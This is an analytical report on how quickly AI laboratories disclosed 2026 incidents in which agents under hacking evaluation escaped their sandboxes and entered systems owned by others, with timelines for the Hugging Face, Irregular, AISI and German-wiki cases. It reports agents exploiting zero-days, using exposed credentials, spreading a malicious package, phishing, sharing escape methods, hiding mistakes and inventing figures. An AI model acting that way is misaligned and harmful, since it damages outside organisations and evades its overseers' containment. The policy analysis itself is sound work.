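# Disclosure deadlines for AI incidents in which models break into systems their developers do not own

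## Software flaws, break-ins and misbehaving models: what there is to disclose

A disclosure deadline fixes how long an organisation may wait before it tells somebody about a security problem. Data protection law has long set such deadlines for companies that lose personal data, and researchers who find flaws in other people's software have often set them for the companies that have to repair it. The deadlines became urgent for AI laboratories in 2026, because models that the laboratories were training or testing got into other people's computer systems. The best-known case came in July, when models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The laboratories told the people affected, the authorities and the public at very different speeds.

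### Flaws, intrusions, agents and sandboxes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in a system that lets someone do what its owner has not permitted. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines the term to cover any conditions or behaviours that "allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", so a careless configuration can count as well as a programming error. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maker does not know of it and so has had no days to fix it.

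An intrusion is unauthorised access to a system that belongs to someone else, and the owner of that system is the affected party. Vulnerabilities and intrusions often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A flaw can sit in a program for years without anyone exploiting it, and an intruder can log in with a password found in a public file without exploiting any software flaw. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models in the July case exploited zero-days and also logged in with stolen credentials.

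The intruder in these cases was an agent, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define as an AI system that accomplishes tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent receives a goal and a set of tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and works out the steps itself with little or no human approval of each one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary AI system's failure may come down to a single input and output, while an agent's failure unfolds over a long run of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory reads and contacts with other systems. This is the important difference for reporting, because nobody can explain an agent's failure without the record of that run.

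Developers (the laboratories that train the models) use evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks, to measure what an agent can do. Sometimes an outside firm or institute, the evaluator, runs the tests for them. In hacking evaluations, the agent tries to exploit vulnerabilities inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated so that nothing the agent does can reach a real system. In practice the sandbox usually has some connection to the outside, because programming work requires outside software packages. In OpenAI's test environment, that connection was an internally hosted program that fetched and stored packages, and the models got out through a zero-day in that program.

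A laboratory may switch off a model's safeguards before testing its hacking ability so that the score reflects what the model is capable of. A released model is normally trained to refuse dangerous requests, and developers often add classifiers, separate programs that monitor the traffic and can block it. With both in place, a low score could mean that the model was unable to do the task or only that it declined. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what it could do if its safeguards failed, because users talk models out of their refusals and a thief who obtained a model could remove the safeguards. OpenAI said it ran the evaluation without its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximal cyber capabilities.

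The least restrained version of a model is the one instructed to attack things, so the sandbox has to prevent harm that refusals and classifiers would prevent elsewhere. Guidance issued by US agencies in October 2026 mainly concerns unreleased agents that run "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Victims may also struggle to identify an unreleased model because no outsider has seen it. When Hugging Face first described the attack on its servers, it could not say which model was behind it.

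### Three reasons for telling someone

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder of a vulnerability tells those who can fix it before telling everyone else. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, whose names for the roles are widely used. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, often the same person, takes it to the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks the report and prepares a fix. Deployers, the organisations that run the product, install it. If the vendor does not answer, or if the flaw affects many vendors' products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in. During the embargo, those who know of the flaw keep it secret so that the fix can be ready before the flaw is made public.

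Coordinated disclosure aims to keep attackers from gaining an advantage before a flaw is fixed. Publishing details without a fix shows them how to exploit it. Permanent silence is also risky, because deployers cannot act on a danger they do not know about and, as CERT/CC points out, someone else can find the same flaw. Embargoes also leak, especially when they are long or include many people. Once attackers are using the flaw, the case for disclosing it quickly is stronger.

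Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) depends on someone answering the reports. In May 2026 a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian tried to report that cloud keys belonging to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, were in a public code repository. Nine of his emails went unanswered, and the agency learned of the exposed keys when a journalist asked about them. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) discusses this episode alongside the advice that CISA and four allied authorities gave software suppliers in July, which was to acknowledge a report within a stated time, ideally two or three business days, and to promise good-faith researchers that they will not face anti-hacking charges.

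Breach notification tells people who may already have been harmed that someone has entered a system or seen the data in it, so that they can change passwords, look for anything the intruder left behind and watch their accounts. The duty to notify usually falls on the organisation that suffered the breach. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to access to it. A legal commentary on the Hugging Face case, published by Mondaq, concludes that this definition has never required a human attacker. An organisation therefore has the same duties whether an AI agent or a criminal gang broke into it.

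Notifying an authority serves a separate purpose, which is to protect the next potential victims. The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 with this in mind. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* explains that when one water or power company reports an attack, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants to be able to warn the others.

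Accident reporting has a longer-term purpose. Airlines, hospitals and industrial plants record accidents and near misses (events that could have become accidents) so that the whole field can find out why they happen. Ezell and colleagues describe how aviation investigators sort the causes of an accident into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the quality of supervision, and the way the organisation runs. A near miss is nearly as useful as a crash for finding causes, because the same causes were at work and only the outcome differed. Most readers of these reports have no connection to the event.

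AI has no equivalent of comparable depth. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but Ezell and colleagues note that they rest largely on voluntary and publicly available information, so they usually lack the agent's chain of thought. This is the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts, and it is often the best evidence of why the model acted as it did. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people tend to confuse. Information sharing is continuous, goes in many directions and aims at collective learning, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about a particular event. A legal deadline fits incident reporting much more easily than information sharing.

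### Why an agent's intrusion falls under all three

When an agent escapes its sandbox through an unknown flaw and enters another company's servers, there is a vulnerability for a vendor to fix, a breach for the affected company to clean up, and a failure of the model and its containment that every other laboratory could learn from. Each calls for a different report to a different recipient. The affected company needs technical details at once, but the vendor wants them kept quiet until a patch is ready.

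Such events are hard to place in official categories. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two classes on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): attacks on AI systems, and harm that results from the misuse or malfunction of AI. The July intrusion belongs in the second class for the developer, but for Hugging Face it was an ordinary cybersecurity incident with an unusual attacker. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST still intends to treat the two separately, with one part of its revised guidance for cyber incidents and possibly another for misuse and malfunction.

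The October guidance, which NIST issued with CISA and the National Security Agency, comes closer. It introduces the "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises this as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The system is the target of a cybersecurity incident and the source of a control incident, and one event can be both. The word "uninstructed" excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or document and the agent follows them. That exclusion makes sense for studying why models overstep, but less sense for deciding whom to warn, because a company whose passwords have been stolen is no better off if the agent was tricked. The co-founder of a security firm makes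 a similar complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He has a product to sell to potential victims, but the argument does not depend on his word.

Much of the difficulty comes from the developer's conflict of interest. In CVD the reporter is normally an outsider with nothing to hide, and CERT/CC advises vendors to presume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw means well. Recent work on AI flaws follows the same pattern. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a single form through which someone who finds a flaw in an AI system can alert several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. After an agent's intrusion, however, the developer has to inform outsiders. The developer is also a finder, since its agent discovered the flaw, and OpenAI reported the flaw in its package program to the vendor.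 But a developer that explains how its agent found such a flaw is also admitting to a break-in, which gives it a reason to disclose the incident late or only in part.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. The affected party can see commands arriving and files leaving, but not what task the agent had, what it was trying to achieve, or which other companies' systems it accessed the same night. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reconstructed much of it from its own records, so the developer's logs are not always the only record. But they are when the affected party notices nothing, and then nobody outside the developer can start an inquiry.

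Finally, a break-in may happen without anyone intending it. The evaluation did call for advanced hacking, but against test problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Criminal law is poorly suited to such cases. The basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that the access is unauthorised. According to the commentary on Mondaq, it is untested how this requirement applies to the operator of an autonomous agent. A disclosure duty limited to crimes or malicious attacks could therefore miss these events.

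### Four dates

Four dates matter in every such case, and an invented example shows how they relate. A laboratory is testing an agent's hacking ability. On 3 March, the agent escapes through an unknown flaw and copies a password file from a firm that books hospital appointments. Nobody notices until 14 April, when an engineer reading old logs for another reason sees traffic to an outside address and traces it to the firm.

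| Date | Day | Event | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 0 | The agent enters the firm's server | Occurrence |
| 14 April | 42 | The engineer finds the traces | Learning |
| 24 April | 52 | The laboratory writes to the firm | Notice |
| 2 June | 91 | The laboratory posts an account on its website | Publication |

Notice means a private report to an affected party or an authority, and publication means telling everyone. An incident may require several notices. In this example, the maker of the flawed software also needs one, and perhaps a regulator does too.

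The three gaps have different causes. The first 42 days passed because nobody was looking. For the next ten, the laboratory knew that the passwords had been taken but the firm did not. The last 39 may have been usefully spent on a patch or may simply have been delay; the dates alone do not show which. A three-day notice deadline that ran from the break-in would have expired on 6 March, more than five weeks before anyone at the laboratory knew of it. If the deadline ran from when the laboratory learned of the break-in, it would have expired on 17 April, and the laboratory would have missed it by a week. But a deadline of this second kind does nothing to shorten the first gap, and it favours laboratories that rarely check their logs.

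The date on which a developer learns of an incident is also open to dispute. It is the day the developer first has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. If an automatic monitor had raised an alert on 5 March that no one opened, or an outside evaluator had spotted the traffic in late March and said nothing, the laboratory could still maintain that it learned on 14 April, though the firm would probably disagree.

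Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether a break-in that causes no damage counts. Had the agent logged in, looked around and left without copying anything, the firm might have no damage to report. Such a break-in might well fall outside the OECD's definition, which Ezell and colleagues use, because it requires harm of a listed kind. The definition that Longpre and colleagues adopt would cover it, because it also includes violations of policy. Reporting duties can differ in the same way. A harm-based rule applies only once a stated kind or amount of damage has occurred or is imminent, while an event-based rule applies whenever a stated kind of event occurs, regardless of the damage. If the agent had left the sandbox without touching anyone else's system, there would be no affected party to notify, though other laboratories might still want to know about the flaw that let it out.

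So two choices have to be made together: which of the four dates should start a deadline, and for which events?

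## What happened in 2026 and how long each disclosure took

Laboratories, evaluators and some affected parties have published enough dates to estimate how long disclosure took for most of the 2026 incidents. A laboratory's account may give the exact day its staff found an intrusion, but press reports often give only the month it happened. In one case, outside researchers inferred the discovery date from visits to a website.

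### Hugging Face published before OpenAI knew

Hugging Face's own staff detected the July intrusion, and the company disclosed it later that week, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder entered its production infrastructure (the live systems that serve its users) and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the way in, rebuilt the compromised machines, begun replacing its credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It was still checking whether the intruder had touched customer or partner data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

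OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the compromise to 11–13 July. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were the cause when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It had read the announcement and, as an ordinary customer, wanted to find out whether its own data was affected.

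Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

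OpenAI learned of the intrusion nine days after 11 July, notified Hugging Face less than a day later and published one day after that. It would have met even a one-day deadline for notice if the deadline ran from the date it learned of the intrusion. By the time OpenAI notified it, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and warned its users. Through the notice, Hugging Face learned who the intruder was and gained access to the other half of the evidence.

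The date of learning is less clear than this timeline suggests, because OpenAI had earlier signs that its agents were exceeding their limits:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to, and saw agents leaving messages for one another in the program that supplied software packages.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
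- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package program. They took it offline, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

These early signals came before the Hugging Face intrusion, so they could not have revealed it, but they did show that containment was failing. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. On 13 and 26 May, agents in other runs used Hugging Face users' access tokens that someone had left exposed on the internet. If using a stranger's exposed token counts as an intrusion, the first one came more than nine weeks before OpenAI's notice of 20 July. OpenAI says its staff noticed the forbidden internet access in May, but does not say they noticed the use of the tokens.

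OpenAI reported the software flaw much faster. It found the compromised package program on 5 July and reported the vulnerability to the program's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, but no outsider heard about the agents that had found it. The agents later used a different flaw to get out and reach Hugging Face.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI had also found a few more accounts that agents had entered during other evaluations, and it was still notifying the owners of the services. The 20 July notice date therefore applies only to Hugging Face.

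The evidence for the earlier signals, which staff saw in May and June, comes mainly from OpenAI itself. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the case. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

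### Four laboratories and one test environment

The next group of cases came from tests run by Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv whose clients, according to ComplexDiscovery, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did, and some of them treated real systems as part of the exercise and attacked them.

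Anthropic was the first to find this out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face and in response to it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. On the first day it found transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, each affecting a different organisation:

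- Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure.
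- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's web application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, between 85 and 114 days before Anthropic identified it on Friday 24 July, depending on the exact date. Anthropic sent notices to Irregular and the three organisations three days later, on Monday 27 July. When it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July, it had still not managed to reach one of the three. The two it did reach had noticed nothing, so they would have gone on using compromised systems if Anthropic had not looked for the incidents and told them.

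Anthropic also told the team that runs PyPI. Anthropic's account does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package, some of which may also have been automated scanners.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had notified it on 29 July of a similar case, in which an OpenAI model exploited a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target. The model found credentials for the site and used them. OpenAI says that the affected third parties were notified, but it does not give the date of that notification or of the model's entry into the site. The only known interval is the six days between OpenAI learning of the case and publishing it.

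Meta confirmed a case of its own the same week. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson for the firm had declined to say whether other clients were affected, because the investigation was still going on.

There was at least one other client. On 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks* reports Google's account that the model guessed a password in one case and used credentials found in public code repositories in the other two. Irregular said it had told the relevant developers in late July. If so, Irregular already knew about Google when it declined to answer on 7 August.

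Google had decided an announcement was unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A Google executive said the model stopped in all three cases and the company had made sure the three companies knew. Google also said it had notified the authorities. These statements include no dates, so the three companies may have found out in July or in September. The public found out 50 days after Anthropic's post about the same test environment.

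### Who told whom in the Irregular cases

According to Anthropic, it found the incidents in a review of its own transcripts and notified Irregular on 27 July. It maintains that neither company had known of the open internet connection before that review. Some coverage gives the impression that Irregular discovered the problem. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told four laboratories in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests.

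The available dates favour Anthropic's version. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which is undated, says containment began "after working with one of our customers on the issue". It also identifies the 30 July disclosure, which was Anthropic's, as the first. OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July, two days after Anthropic's notice. Most likely, Anthropic told Irregular, which went through its logs and then told the other laboratories. Irregular's later statement about telling "the relevant AI developers" is accurate if it refers to OpenAI, Meta and Google. The accounts do not give the day Meta or Google heard.

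On this reading, OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic's review. That review led Irregular to check its logs, which revealed another intrusion by an OpenAI model. This sequence took eight days and is the clearest example from 2026 of one laboratory's publication leading others to find incidents they had missed.

Two smaller conflicts remain, over the dates and the number of incidents. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic, which has the transcripts, dates its earliest to April. Irregular attributes everything to a single evaluation scenario and says the later disclosures are "not materially separate incidents", while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios.

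Both descriptions may be fair for different purposes. Engineers had one fault to fix in the test environment, but each organisation that a model had entered needed its own notice. Irregular also reports that models from several of its customers attacked the same real company because the test used that company's name. That company may therefore have been owed notices by more than one laboratory, each of which knew only about its own model.

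Irregular says it withheld its own account until the customers concerned had published theirs, out of respect for their processes. Suppliers normally extend this courtesy to clients, but here it meant that the only company able to see the whole pattern was the last to disclose.

### The British institute's own test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in its own tests at about the same time. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the classifiers. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but AISI identified 19 events in which they went beyond it.

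Most of the events involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Martin reports that it posed online as invented people, slipped malicious code into a real software project and targeted real developers with phishing emails (messages meant to trick the recipient into giving up access). Two events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed and registered accounts with outside internet services. It also made a server carrying attack code reachable from the public internet. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

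The evaluation began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August and, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reported publicly on 4 August. The public report came at most ten days after the evaluation began, about as fast as in the Hugging Face case and far faster than in the cases from Irregular's tests.

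The difference between AISI's and Anthropic's disclosure times came mostly from detection. AISI noticed within three days, whereas Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its cases. After noticing, AISI took seven days to publish and Anthropic took six.

AISI also learned of the incident on 28 July, six days before OpenAI did on 3 August. If the duty to notify fell on OpenAI alone and ran from the day it learned, those six days would not count toward any deadline. OpenAI's account does not give a date on which AISI notified the owners of the outside services, and the recipients of the phishing emails presumably needed a warning sooner than either laboratory did.

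### A German wiki fills with posts

DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. On 24 May an OpenAI agent managed to write to it, and roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names followed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were working on timed web-research tasks and used the wiki to share answers, source links and methods for escaping their sandboxes.

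A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages. Fortune reports that one agent then posted the location of a backup page for the others to find. On 21 June, the wiki's records showed visits from addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco that resembled a person browsing. The editing stopped the next day.

OpenAI said nothing in public at first. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on Friday 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. It said it had handled the episode as a research matter, while the Hugging Face case had gone through its security process.

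The researchers infer from the visits that OpenAI employees learned of the activity and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong, since the editing had gone on for four weeks and ended within a day or so of the visit. It does not show who at OpenAI knew or how much they understood. If OpenAI learned of the posts on 21 June, it took 28 days to do so and another 76 to acknowledge them, which it did only after outsiders had published. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI contacted the wiki's owner, or when they first did.

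This was an intrusion only in a loose sense, because wikis are open to edits by strangers. The moderator still had to clean up a site full of machine-written text, with no way to find out where it came from. A further report in Fortune (2026), published two days after its first, describes activity on other sites, with close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested the address of one campus news page tens of thousands of times. Their requests, including one user's access key for a crime-data service, ended up in a public log.

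### Government websites and the police

In June, an agent reached an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The developer discovered this in August and gave notice on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August the developer made the discovery.

Sending notice to a general mailbox also makes the date of notice uncertain, as the unanswered emails to CISA about its exposed keys suggest. A developer can send a message on time that no responsible person reads for a week. It therefore matters whether the deadline should count as met when the developer sends the message or when somebody replies, especially if the recipient is a large government department with no obvious contact for this kind of problem.

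In October Anthropic disclosed that agents had filed visa forms on a live government website and that one had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. These cases may not have involved a break-in, since government forms and police tip lines accept messages from the public. The harm would come from officials acting on what they received. Police may follow up a tip within hours, so notice that arrives weeks later can be too late to prevent a wasted investigation or a visit to an innocent person. It is not established how much time passed between these events, their discovery and any notice to the officials concerned.

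There are equally few dates for another Anthropic case, a fourth hacking incident that ETV Bharat mentions. Anthropic reported it in September after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns.

### Notices to more than 100 organisations

The named cases are a small part of the total. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began a broad review of its agents' activity. By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

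Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) adds that OpenAI was searching through roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expected the work to take months. OpenAI said that in some cases models had used internet access in unintended ways or had lacked restrictions that, in retrospect, they should have had. It had found nothing more severe than the Hugging Face intrusion.

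The figure counts organisations that received a notice, which may be more or fewer than the number of incidents, and it covers unauthorised activity of widely varying seriousness. It might include both a company whose web page an agent overloaded and one whose account an agent entered. There is no breakdown by date, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a typical recipient waited three days or three months. The figure does show that notices were still going out 68 days after OpenAI first told Hugging Face about its agents, with much of the data still to search.

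### The intervals side by side

Where an account gives only a month, the intervals in the table are ranges. Irregular gives the date for Meta and Google as "late July". The table uses 27–31 July for this, because Irregular itself heard from Anthropic on the 27th. All dates are in 2026, and the last three columns are in days.

| Case | Occurrence | Learning | Notice to affected party | Publication | Occurrence to learning | Learning to notice | Learning to publication |
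|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (disputable) | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July (one of three not reached) | 30 July | 85–114 | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Unknown | 29 July | Unknown | 4 August | Unknown | Unknown | 6 |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Unknown | Late July | Unknown | 3–7 August | Unknown | Unknown | 3–11 |
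| Google, Irregular's tests | May | Late July | Unknown | 18 September | 57–91 | Unknown | 49–53 |
| UK AISI's test runs | 25–28 July | 28 July (AISI), 3 August (OpenAI) | Unknown | 4 August | 0–3 | Unknown | 7 from AISI's learning |
| German wiki | 24 May | 21 June (inferred) | Unknown | 4 September by researchers, 5 September by OpenAI | 28 | Unknown | 76 |
| Medicare statistics portal | June | August | 10 September | Unknown | 32–91 | 10–40 | Unknown |
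| Anthropic, visa forms and police tip | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The table has the least data on the delay that matters most to the people affected, which is the time between a developer learning of an incident and telling them. Only three of the nine rows allow any estimate of it. Laboratories usually give their publication date, because blog posts are dated, but they often write only that they notified those affected, without saying when.

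### Manifold Security's ledger

Manifold Security keeps a larger ledger of 59 incidents and puts the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure at 70 days. Most of the core details of the incidents are missing. Manifold sells security products, so it benefits commercially when incidents look numerous and badly handled. Its entries need checking against the original accounts, but the missing details make that difficult.

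The larger problem is that the 70-day median, measured from first action to disclosure, combines the time a developer takes to learn of an incident with the time it then takes to tell anyone. The median would be 70 days if developers typically took 68 days to notice an incident and two to report it, but also if they noticed in two days and waited another 68 to report it. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, while slow reporting calls for a deadline.

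Two incidents in the table took a similar total time to disclose, but the delay after the developer learned of them differed widely. Anthropic published its earliest incident between 91 and 120 days after it occurred, and OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki 104 days after the first post. Anthropic published six days after learning of its incident, while OpenAI took 76 days if the researchers are right that it learned of the wiki on 21 June. If that date is right, a three-day deadline running from the date of learning would have brought the wiki to light in June, but it would have made almost no difference to when Anthropic published.

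For seven of the cases, we can estimate the time between the developer learning of the incident and its publication. The median is six or seven days, a tenth of Manifold's figure. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and probably understates the usual delay, because a laboratory that acted quickly has more reason to publish its dates. The two slow cases, Google's and the wiki, are also the two that outsiders made public.

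A median like this also depends on what the compiler counts. Irregular's misconfiguration could be one entry, four (one for each laboratory) or more (one for each organisation whose systems were entered). Several entries with the same cause and similar delays would pull the median towards those delays. Disclosure can mean a private notice or a public statement, and in Google's case these may have been weeks apart. In the Hugging Face case, the victim published five days before the developer did.

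The median time to disclosure for 2026 is likely to rise as the searches continue, even if every laboratory reports each new discovery on the day it makes it, because the ledger includes only incidents that have already been disclosed. If an agent entered a company's server in May and OpenAI finds the traces in its 50 petabytes of data in December, that incident will have taken at least six months to disclose, and no count made in October could have included it.

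## Why laboratories disclosed at different speeds

Irregular's tests come close to a natural experiment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used the same evaluator and learned within about a week of one another that their models had entered real systems. Anthropic and OpenAI published after six days, while Google took about seven weeks. Most of that difference probably comes from the laboratories' own decisions.

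Other delays in 2026 may have occurred because a developer did not class the event as a security incident, wanted to finish its investigation, noticed the event late, or depended on an evaluator for the facts. The developer may also have known that an outsider could publish first.

### Security incident or research finding

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI stayed silent about the German wiki because it treated the episode as one more instance of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared. Researchers who see a model misbehave tend to collect more examples and write them up together, whereas a security team that finds an intrusion contains it and warns people. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its disclosures had been ad hoc. The company had often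 waited to combine several instances in one report, or had added them to the system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

The dates support this explanation. On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports of misbehaviour. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had found one case on 9 August, another on 9 July and at least three on 25 May, so it disclosed these cases 38 to 114 days after finding them.

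| Case | How the developer treated it | Who outside knew before it published | Days from learning to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Security incident | Hugging Face, which had already published | 1 |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | Security incident | Irregular, PyPI's team and two affected parties, all told by Anthropic | 6 |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Security incident | Irregular | 6 |
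| Google, Irregular's tests | Test in which the safety checks worked | Irregular and, at some point, the three companies | 49–53 |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Research finding | A moderator, later outside researchers | 76 (inferred) |
| OpenAI, model rewriting its own instructions | Research finding | Nobody known | 38 |
| OpenAI, models hiding mistakes in training | Research finding | Nobody known | 69 |
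| OpenAI, model using an exposed key | Research finding | Nobody known | 114 |

The last case in the table shows how much can depend on an incident's label. A model looking up earnings figures for a California county found someone's API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another) exposed on the internet and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. A researcher may be most interested in the invented figures, but for the key's owner, the incident is that a stranger used their credentials. The agents in the Hugging Face case got into some of the accounts the same way.

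OpenAI based its decision not to publish the wiki episode on the effect on security. Google instead considered whether its safety checks had worked, which is a judgement about the model's behaviour. Either test can leave out an event that the owner of the affected system would want to know about.

OpenAI has a fair point about the lack of a standard. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for investigating "serious incidents or critical safety incidents", and a dormant wiki full of machine-written posts does not clearly fit either category. The Next Web finds the same gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed.

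But classification does not explain every delay. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, only after outsiders made it public. The intrusion was a security incident by any definition. OpenAI may not have known about it earlier, or may have known and not disclosed it.

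### Finishing the investigation first

Early reports of an intrusion are often wrong or incomplete. OpenAI, for instance, learned of the four accounts on other services only after its first announcement. Publishing technical details early can also help other attackers.

The UK AI Security Institute took a week to publish, for good reasons. It first told GitHub, the code-hosting platform its agents had misused, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It published while still agreeing the scope of an outside review with METR. Anthropic published before it had reached one of its three affected parties, and OpenAI released its first statement about Hugging Face 36 days before its technical report.

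All three organisations therefore published a first account long before they had a full one. The wish to investigate can explain a delay of several days and the omission of some details. It explains Google's seven weeks less well, and it hardly applies to the wiki, where OpenAI's stated reason was that the episode did not need disclosing.

### Late detection

Nearly all the delay in disclosing Anthropic's cases from Irregular's tests came before anyone at the company knew about them. Some of OpenAI's delays were also due to late discovery. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models uploaded files to public hosting services in October 2025 and January 2026 so that they could cite them. OpenAI says it discovered this on 25 May, about seven months after the first upload. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed insufficient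 security controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

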